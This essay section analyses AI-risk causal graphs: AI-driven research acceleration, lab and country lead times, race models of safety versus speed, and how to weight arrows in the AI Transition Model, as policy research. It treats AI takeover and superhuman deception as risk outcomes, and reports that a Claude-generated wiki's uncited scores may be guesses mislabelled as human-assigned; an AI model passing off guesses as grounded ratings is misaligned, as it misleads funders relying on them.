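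Nobody knows how far AI labour can replace experiments. Experiments clearly matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour substitutes for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Lifland expects that projects with vast amounts of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments, so experiments would limit progress less.

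People can be a bottleneck too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as its AI model, Claude, writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If coding takes half a project's time, even instant coding would make the project only twice as fast.

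AI may also improve some algorithms much more than others. Say a training run has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a hundred times more efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve the other part. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the apples on the low branches. Early gains from such agents may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

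### Testing the loop on 2026 evidence

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the arrows in the loop from existing data. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, p/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so p/b is 1. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. Tenfold more training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, and they assume tenfold better efficiency does the same. With these figures, the loop sustains an acceleration by itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

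Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9% a point, which is a fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If b is 1 and chips and staff don't grow, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

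That result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. If research effort now grows fivefold a year instead, and efficiency still triples, the threshold rises to about 23%. Faster growth in effort is plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

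The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's risk report described its research in August as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% a point, below all of these thresholds.

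However, the average gain per point can be below the 15% threshold even when recent gains are above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but the last four points would each add about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

They also suggest estimating the gain from what AI companies spend. Older data imply that making an AI researcher one ECI point more capable is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the gain per point is that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget that goes on running AI researchers. Even at 30%, the share would have to be about half for the gain to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share, and knowing it could settle much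 of the argument.

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude worked fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

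That is a large change in six months, although the rating isn't independent, because a model was rating its own company's use of AI. But the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure q. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up research much if the remaining tasks take most of the time. The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day doesn't measure q either, since more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

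A faster trend in capability would be more direct evidence. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI sees faster growth in the ECI since early 2024. The faster growth began about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so research automation can hardly have started it. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

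That seems the best reading of the evidence, but it is uncertain. In a 2026 note for METR, two of Cunningham's group call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that current evidence is too poor to forecast automated AI research and that most of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

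All these thresholds also assume that compute stays fixed, so they ignore the loop in which revenue pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the research loop, and that the total has to exceed one. With a 9% gain per ECI point, the research loop contributes about 0.56. By their formula, the total would reach one if each point also raised spending on training compute by about 7%, or by less if spending on experiments and on running AI researchers rose too. They have not yet estimated that effect, and they expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

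### From effective compute to capability

The arrow from effective compute to capability may be weaker than it looks. ECI scores have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, but newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute. A regression that doesn't account for this will overestimate the effect of compute. If the true slope were half as steep, the threshold for the research loop would double to about 30% a point.

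The practical value of an ECI point also varies. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Capability can therefore rise linearly on the index while its effects on research or risk accelerate.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, since an hour of skilled work means roughly the same thing in any year, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. AI systems have already reached the ceiling on other tests. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research, their success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later. Once scores reach the ceiling, more compute appears to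 have no effect, so a modeller who uses them to estimate the arrow from compute to capability will make it too weak.

Treating capability as one variable is a bigger problem than the choice of test. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow kind has to improve for the research loop to accelerate. AI could become far better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as speeding up code, while improving slowly at managing a business. This may already be happening to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

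The AI Futures Model also separates coding from research taste, and its developers call its link from research ability to general ability very rough. The abilities that matter most for AI risk may be different again. Davidson says the Full Takeoff Model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, though both probably increase with what it does predict. A graph of AI takeover needs nodes for abilities like these, each with its own arrow from effective compute. It also needs a node for the compute available to run AI systems, because training determines what one copy can do but not how many copies can work at once.

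## Modelling lead time

The danger from a powerful AI system depends partly on how soon others will have one like it. A developer can stop to test a model if it is far ahead, but may feel it has no time if rivals are close behind. Most graphs of AI risk therefore include the front-runner's lead, but "lead" can mean two quantities that sometimes move in opposite directions.

### Months and capability

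A capability lead is the gap between leader and follower at one moment, on a scale such as effective compute. Lead time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability:

lead time = capability gap / follower's growth rate

Researchers usually express gaps in effective compute as orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. A leader that is 0.4 orders of magnitude ahead has 2.5 times the follower's effective compute. If the follower gains 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, it needs four months to reach the leader's present level. That rate is about 16-fold a year, close to the lower estimates of how fast effective compute is growing. If automated research tripled the rate to 3.6 orders of magnitude a year, the follower would need only 1.3 months to cover the same gap.

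If the follower instead stays four months behind however fast it grows, the gap is 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5) at the slower rate and 1.2 (a factor of 16) at the faster one. So when everyone speeds up, lead time shrinks, the capability gap grows, or both.

A graph needs separate nodes for lead time and the capability gap because they have different effects. Testing and safety research take time, so they depend mainly on lead time. The leader's ability to dominate its rivals depends more on the capability gap. The effects would differ less if AI systems did most of the safety research. The leader might then do as much safety work in 1.3 months as it can in four months now, but only if safety research had sped up as much as everything else.

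Most published figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, which equals lead time only if growth is steady. If the leader passed the follower's present level four months ago, when growth was a steady 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and growth triples today, the follower will reach the leader's present level in 1.3 months. Published lags therefore overstate lead time when progress is accelerating.

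### Who is ahead of whom

The lead between laboratories determines how much pressure each company is under. The lead between countries affects government decisions, such as whether to restrict chip exports. A third gap separates closed models, which people can use only through the developer, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. This gap matters most for misuse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

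Leads between laboratories are short. The table uses release dates from Epoch AI and scores on its benchmark index, the ECI.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI score | Days until a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
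| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |

GPT-5.5 Pro took the top place in April with a score of 159.4. None of the five models in the table held it for more than eight weeks. Some of the changes may be noise, since each new leader scored less than two points above the last, and the uncertainty range for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 154 to 165. Release dates also don't cover models that a company uses internally, so its real lead could be longer or shorter than its public one.

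The gap between open-weight and closed models is longer. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Small differences in score can change the lag in months considerably. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would only have tied with GPT-5 and been more than eight months behind.

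Kimi K2.6 also has the highest score of the Chinese models in that comparison, open or closed, so the same model determines both the open-weight gap and the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps could still diverge. If an American company released the weights of its best model, the open-weight gap would close immediately. Chinese companies could then use that model, but they would not necessarily be able to train one like it.

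A lag of a few months can look small compared with the gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scores 51 on that index, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a general gap of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on external data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A correction that large would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. It also warns of a possible bias the other way, because private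 testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

For a graph of cyberattacks, the relevant lag is how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. But a later joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, was the best open model at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by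 a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as a possible reason. If distillation transfers some abilities better than others, a single lag for "capability" will be wrong for most of them.

### What lengthens or shortens a lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) show in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why cheaper training may not help followers catch up. Better chips and algorithms increase the performance that a dollar of training compute buys. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs have an access effect, since more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, since every developer, including the leaders, can reach a higher level on the same budget.

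Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a training run, the follower spends $100 million, and efficiency, meaning the effective compute a dollar buys, triples each year. A capability that costs $1 billion today will be within the follower's budget in 2.1 years. By then the leader's $1 billion will buy what would cost $10 billion today, so the leader will still be ahead by a factor of ten. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, the follower would need only one year, but the tenfold gap would remain. The graph should therefore have a plus arrow from efficiency to each developer's capability, because faster efficiency growth shortens lead time without closing the capability gap.

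That result depends on three assumptions that Pilz and colleagues state: spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap, and they may keep their best methods secret, which would widen it further. Publishing a model's weights narrows the gap because it gives everyone the model's abilities at once.

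The shape of the link from performance to usefulness also matters. If a new ability appears suddenly above some threshold, the leader may be the only one to have it for a while. If extra performance stops being useful, the leader stops gaining and followers catch up, as happened with recognising handwritten digits, which was effectively solved in the early 2000s. A small lead can still be valuable in contests such as algorithmic trading, where being slightly faster than a competitor is enough to win.

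Some dangerous abilities need so little compute that a lead in compute offers hardly any protection. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, which was trained with about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. They think similar biological tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. The compute gap between the largest laboratories would be the wrong node for modelling that pathway.

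### How a lead affects risk

A lead can reduce risk by giving a developer time to test its models and fix problems, and by making it less tempting to cut corners. It can also increase risk by giving one company or country power over everyone else, even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Each of these routes should therefore have its own arrow, because a single arrow from lead to catastrophe would have no clear sign.

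The route through safety work needs one more node, the amount of lead the developer spends on that work. A company that uses a four-month lead to build a stronger model is no safer than one with no lead. Lead time also behaves like a stock. A company that pauses capability research for three months of a four-month lead has only one month left for its next model, unless its rivals slow down as well.

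### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the temptation to skimp on safety in a race to build AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The variable e, called "enmity", is how much the team minds losing.

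Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. If the lead is zero, the leader takes no precautions.

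Extra teams make a close race more likely. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The chance is 50% with two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Publishing accurate measures of who is ahead could therefore increase the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

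In this model the leader always uses its lead to improve safety, because it would lose everything in a disaster and knows exactly how likely one is. A leader that thought disaster unlikely would have much less reason to do so. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hits every team equally. Each unit of safety is assumed to reduce speed by one unit. Capability never changes, so no team can use its lead to get further ahead.

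*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety makes AGI less likely to cause doom but delays it. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed and makes doom more likely.

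They find that each firm expects to gain from building AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which firms race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 100. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, but a firm that lets someone else win can expect −60. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, yet each would rather build it than let a rival do so. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses a related model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up despite acknowledging the danger.

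More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have room to invest in safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research, while above it they increase the risk. An arrow from compute to risk therefore can't have a fixed sign in a graph that lets the number of competitors change. For example, a tax on chips might increase the risk in an industry of two firms but reduce it in an industry of ten.

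Both models assume a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. The second point matters for any policy meant to lengthen a lead. If a country speeds up and its rival speeds up equally in response, the capability gap stays the same but the lead time gets shorter.

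### Decisive economic advantage

Whether a lead concentrates power depends on whether it lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes a temporary first-mover advantage from a decisive economic advantage, in which the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Its model has a leading and a following bloc, which could be single countries, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and their hardware.

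Let x be the quality gap and z the deployment gap, both on logarithmic scales. After the head start ends, and while hardware is plentiful, they change according to

dx/dt = λ_x × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λ_z × z

A negative λ means the gap tends to close as the follower imitates the leader. At −0.14, for example, it would halve in five years if nothing else affected it. β measures how much the leader learns from deploying its AI, and ρ how much better AI increases deployment. If λ_x is positive, better AI directly speeds up further improvement, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. But the gaps can also grow when both λs are negative, provided that

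β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are 0.9. The product of β and ρ (0.81) is larger than the product of the λs (0.04), so the lead grows despite rapid imitation. In another, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of β and ρ (0.005) is smaller than the product of the λs (0.0625), so the lead disappears.

Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI, which at first helps the follower. But the leader can use its extra income to buy more hardware, learn from the extra deployment and earn still more. If this reinvestment is strong enough, scarcity ends up protecting the leader.

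Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different values. The gaps closed in only about 20% of runs, whether the head start lasted three months or 24. But a longer head start made extreme results more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years rose from 46% to 62%. About 96% of these extreme cases involved an intelligence explosion.

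These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't estimate how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so 62.5% of runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption. In the rest, β × ρ averaged 0.25, while λ_x × λ_z could not exceed 0.108. Most runs were therefore likely to diverge unless scarce hardware prevented it. The form of the equations also explains why the length of the head start barely affects whether gaps grow, because the starting gap in a linear system doesn't determine whether the gap grows or shrinks. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap would often become very large but stop growing.

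Sytsma's more useful finding is that the follower's attempts to restrict the leader worked better when made earlier. In a test where the follower acted once the leader was five times richer, a medium-strength attempt to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and growth prevented 67.5% of the extreme outcomes when there was no intelligence explosion, but only 6% when there was one.

The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it, so it covers only the route from a lead to concentrated power. It describes the leader's ability to dominate others but not the choice to do so. A graph should therefore have a separate node for how the leader uses its power.

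### Do leaders spend their leads on safety?

There is little direct evidence that they do, but one model gives an idea of what a few months could achieve. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories choose how much of their compute to put into capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that sets the same research share for all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4%.

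The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until racing laboratories chose to put half their compute into research. The common rule is much stricter than it sounds and close to a ban, because by Gan's formula taking 69 months means putting less than 0.1% of compute into capability research.

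A milder slowdown, such as halving the research share, delays the end of the period by only about four months, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. A leader with a four-month lead could therefore do it and finish roughly level with a rival at full speed. At the racing pace, each month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083 in Gan's model, and later months reduce it by less. Even if all three laboratories delayed by four months, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 65% at best. If the model is roughly right, leads as short as the current ones can't replace an agreement.

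A leader's restraint could achieve more if rivals copied it. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly. Gan also finds that rivals slow down, but only part of the way, and warns that this depends on how the prize works. The commitment has to be credible in both models, so a company that can quietly resume full speed should not expect others to follow.

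Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes pausing depend on having a significant lead. This makes sense for one company, since pausing without a lead might put a less careful rival in front, but it works badly as a rule for an industry. If three companies adopted it and were level, none would have to pause, although all three could pause together without any of them losing its place. The rule also depends on how large a lead counts as significant. On the public scores from late 2025 and early 2026, no laboratory could have shown a six-month lead over its nearest rival. The rule could even encourage racing, because a company can say it has to get ahead now so that it can pause later.

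In a graph, such a policy makes the arrow from lead time to safety work conditional. Lead time has no effect below the threshold, and above it the effect depends on whether the company keeps its commitment. In 2025 the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted a set of scenarios by available lead, but that is only an upper limit on the lead a company will use for safety work. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 followed security incidents, so they don't show that longer leads make companies more careful.

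A shared rule on speed would reduce risk without anyone needing a lead, so it needs its own arrow to the pace of research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

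## Giving arrows signs and weights, and ranking the factors

After drawing the nodes and arrows, the modeller has to decide, for each arrow, whether the first factor raises or lowers the second (the arrow's sign) and how strongly (its weight). Modellers usually add this detail to rank the factors. For example, a funder choosing between safety research and biosecurity wants to know which would reduce the risk more, and a graph with weighted arrows seems to show this.

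### The AI Transition Model

The AI Transition Model is a good graph to test because its makers want people to use it to set priorities. The Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki* describes the site as a decision-support tool for funders, researchers and policymakers who are deciding where to put additional money or research time.

The model has seven causes and three outcomes: AI takeover, human-caused catastrophe and long-term lock-in, in which some distribution of power or set of values becomes permanent. The outcomes lead to existential catastrophe. Each arrow is labelled weak, medium or strong. The Longterm Wiki's *Parameter Table* divides the seven causes into 22 narrower factors and scores nearly all of them for how easy they are to change, how uncertain they are, how much they affect existential risk and which way they are heading.

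| Cause | Factors within it, with scores for impact on existential risk |
|---|---|
| Misalignment Potential | Technical AI Safety 85, AI Governance 60, Lab Safety Practices 50 |
| AI Capabilities | Algorithms 75, Adoption 45, Compute (no score) |
| AI Uses | Recursive AI Capabilities 85, Governments 55, Coordination 40, Industries 30 |
| AI Ownership | Companies 50, Countries 45, Shareholders 25 |
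| Civilizational Competence | Governance 55, Adaptability 50, Epistemics 40 |
| Transition Turbulence | Racing Intensity 65, Economic Stability 35 |
| Misuse Potential | Biological Threat Exposure 80, Surprise Threat Exposure 70, Robot Threat Exposure 60, Cyber Threat Exposure 55 |

Even signs are difficult to assign here, because a factor can raise or lower its own group. More technical safety work should lower misalignment potential, while better governance should raise civilisational competence. Of the two factors in Transition Turbulence, racing adds to turbulence and economic stability reduces it. A few factors can't have a sign because it's unclear what they measure. "Companies" could mean the number of companies that own advanced AI, or the share of it owned by companies rather than states. More companies might make lock-in less likely, while a larger share for a few of them might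 make it more likely.

Compute has no scores, although it belongs to the branch with the best data. The page with all these numbers has a quality rating of 24 out of 100. A note beside the rating calls it "human-assigned", but the wiki's documentation says that only an automated pipeline may set quality ratings.

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher who runs the project, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that language models generated the entire wiki, mostly through Anthropic's Claude Code, at a cost of about $3 to $6 for a basic page. Gooen said that a percentage or grade with no citation "might well be a guess by Claude". Gooen thinks the system normally does a decent job but recommends being "a bit paranoid" about specifics.

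Some of the wiki's figures hold up when checked. When asked about a figure of 36% on a page about charitable pledges, Gooen traced it to a report in which eight of 22 donors who had died had fulfilled their pledges. Nobody can check a rating of 85 for the impact of technical safety this way, because it isn't based on a count or measurement. Nor can anyone check a "strong" label on an arrow, unless its maker says what would have made it "medium".

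### When effects pull in opposite directions

Signs alone can't determine the total effect of a factor that acts through two opposed paths. Suppose governments use more AI. Police might catch more terrorists before they could build a weapon, which would make human-caused catastrophe less likely. But a would-be dictator might also find it easier to suppress opposition, which would make lock-in more likely. To use invented numbers, if the first path lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 3 percentage points and the second raises it by 2, more government use reduces the risk by 1 point. If the second raises it by 5, more government use increases the risk by 2 points, even though the signs on the arrows are the same.

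Bayesian network researchers have formal rules for such cases. In a qualitative probabilistic network, which Wellman introduced in 1990, signs replace the probabilities of an ordinary Bayesian network. Renooij and van der Gaag (2013), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, explain that signs multiply along a path, as they do in a causal loop diagram, and add across parallel paths. Two pluses add up to a plus and two minuses to a minus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark. Multiplying a question mark by a plus or a minus, or adding anything to it, gives another question mark. In a graph as dense as the AI Transition Model, a few opposed paths near the top could therefore leave most of the total effects without a sign.

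A question mark can have two causes, according to Liu and Wellman's *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1998). The relationship may really be ambiguous, because its direction changes or depends on context, or the modeller may have lost information by using signs instead of numbers. Government use of AI in the example above is ambiguous only because the sizes of the two effects are missing. Someone who knew them could subtract one from the other.

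An arrow labelled "mixed" is often ambiguous. In one of the race models described earlier, extra resources for each firm can make AI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Suppose they lower the risk by 4 points with two firms and raise it by 4 points with ten. The average effect is zero, which is wrong in both cases. To predict the effect, a modeller needs to know how it varies with the number of firms and how many firms there are. The number of firms should therefore be a node in the graph, with a note that it changes the effect of the arrow from resources to risk.

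Liu and Wellman developed methods that calculate with signs wherever possible and use numbers only for the hard cases. They show that, in the worst case, resolving a trade-off this way may be no easier than doing the whole calculation with numbers. According to Renooij and van der Gaag, these methods also need a complete set of probabilities to fall back on, which a graph of AI risk with only verbal labels does not have.

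### What "strong" should mean

Labels such as strong and weak can sometimes settle a trade-off if they are defined exactly. Renooij and van der Gaag choose a cut-off, δ, and call an arrow strong if switching its source on or off changes the probability of its target by at least δ, whatever the state of the other causes. They call the arrow weak if the change is never more than δ.

In their example, which uses made-up medical data, a patient takes antibiotics. The drugs cure typhoid, which causes diarrhoea, but they also upset the gut bacteria, which causes diarrhoea too. With plain signs, the overall effect of antibiotics on diarrhoea is a question mark, because the two paths have opposite signs. With a cut-off of 0.30, the arrow from antibiotics to typhoid is strong, because the drugs lower the probability of typhoid by 0.34. The arrow from typhoid to diarrhoea is also strong, and both arrows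 on the bacterial path are weak.

Changes in probability multiply along a path. The typhoid path therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the bacterial path raises it by at most 0.09. So the labels are enough to show that antibiotics can't make diarrhoea more likely overall.

They would not have been enough if one arrow on the bacterial path had been strong. That path could then have raised the probability by up to 0.30, while the typhoid path was only certain to lower it by 0.09. Renooij and van der Gaag accept that their method can't resolve every trade-off. They also say that in practice experts can sort the arrows into strong and weak without naming a cut-off. This saves time, but the comparison then works only if all the experts have roughly the same cut-off in mind.

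The AI Transition Model uses "strong" differently. The wiki's style guide for its causal diagrams defines a strong arrow as one that is both direct and well established, so a strong arrow can represent a small effect. Suppose careful trials show that a new test catches 1% of dangerous models, while a few historical comparisons suggest that a treaty would halve the number of such models. Under the style guide's definition, the test's arrow is more likely to count as strong because its effect is better established, even though the treaty's effect may be much larger.

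Whether an influence is direct depends on how much detail the modeller includes. The influence of compute on capability is direct if a single arrow connects them, but becomes indirect if the modeller adds a node for training runs between them.

The size of an effect and the certainty about it need separate labels, because a large effect with good evidence is a reason to act, while a possibly large effect with poor evidence is a reason to do more research. The wiki's parameter table already has separate columns for uncertainty and impact. For example, Surprise Threat Exposure scores 85 for uncertainty and 70 for impact, and Lab Safety Practices scores 40 and 50. It would make sense to label the arrows the same way.

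The style guide also discourages giving all the arrows equal weight, for visual reasons. Varied weights probably make a diagram easier to read, but a model or person following this advice may label one arrow strong and another medium without evidence that they differ. Readers can't tell which differences were added only for appearance.

The guide's ban on loops also affects the weights. Recursive AI Capabilities, presumably the use of AI to improve AI, ties for the highest impact score in the table above. Its importance comes from the research loop described earlier. In a graph without loops, the modeller can draw an arrow from capabilities to AI research or from AI research to capabilities, but not both. A heavier weight on the remaining arrow doesn't make up for the missing one, because a loop's effect depends on how many times it has gone round.

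### Asking for a quantity

A better way to weight an arrow is to ask experts for something measurable, such as the percentage change in one node if another doubled. For example, if AI developers spent twice as many weeks testing each model before release, how much would the number of serious incidents over the following two years change, with everything else held constant? One expert might estimate a 30% fall, and probably between 20% and 40%. Another might estimate a 5% fall, and probably no more than 10%. If asked for a label instead, both might have chosen "medium", which would have hidden their disagreement.

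The expert's answer gives the size of the effect as a central figure and their uncertainty as a range, which keeps the two separate. Researchers can also compare the answer with data later.

The doubling question also exposes poorly defined nodes. An expert can imagine twice as many weeks of testing, but would struggle to say what twice as much "Transition Turbulence" means. A 60% chance can't double, so for probabilities the modeller can instead ask how many percentage points the target would change by if the source rose from one stated level to another.

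Answers of this kind can be combined. Suppose that doubling X raises Y by 40% and doubling Y raises Z by 20%, and that these proportions hold at every level. The arrows' elasticities multiply, as in the research loop, and each one is the base-2 logarithm of its multiplier:

log₂(1.4) ≈ 0.485 and log₂(1.2) ≈ 0.263

Their product is 0.128, so doubling X multiplies Z by 2^0.128, a rise of about 9%. If doubling X also lowers Z by 13% through a second path, the two effects together multiply Z by 1.09 × 0.87, or about 0.95, so Z falls by about 5%. If we knew only that one path was positive and the other negative, we couldn't tell whether Z would rise or fall.

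Experts may not know how strong each effect is. For many arrows in a graph of AI risk, an honest range would run from almost no effect to a very large one. Replacing that range with the word "medium" does not reduce the uncertainty. A modeller can instead carry the wide ranges through the calculation and see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Why labels can't be added up

The AI Transition Model's labels only rank effects as strong, medium or weak. A funder could turn them into numbers, multiply the numbers along each path from a cause to existential catastrophe, and add up the paths, but the numbers would not come from measurements. Wright did something similar with guinea pigs, but he started from measured correlations.

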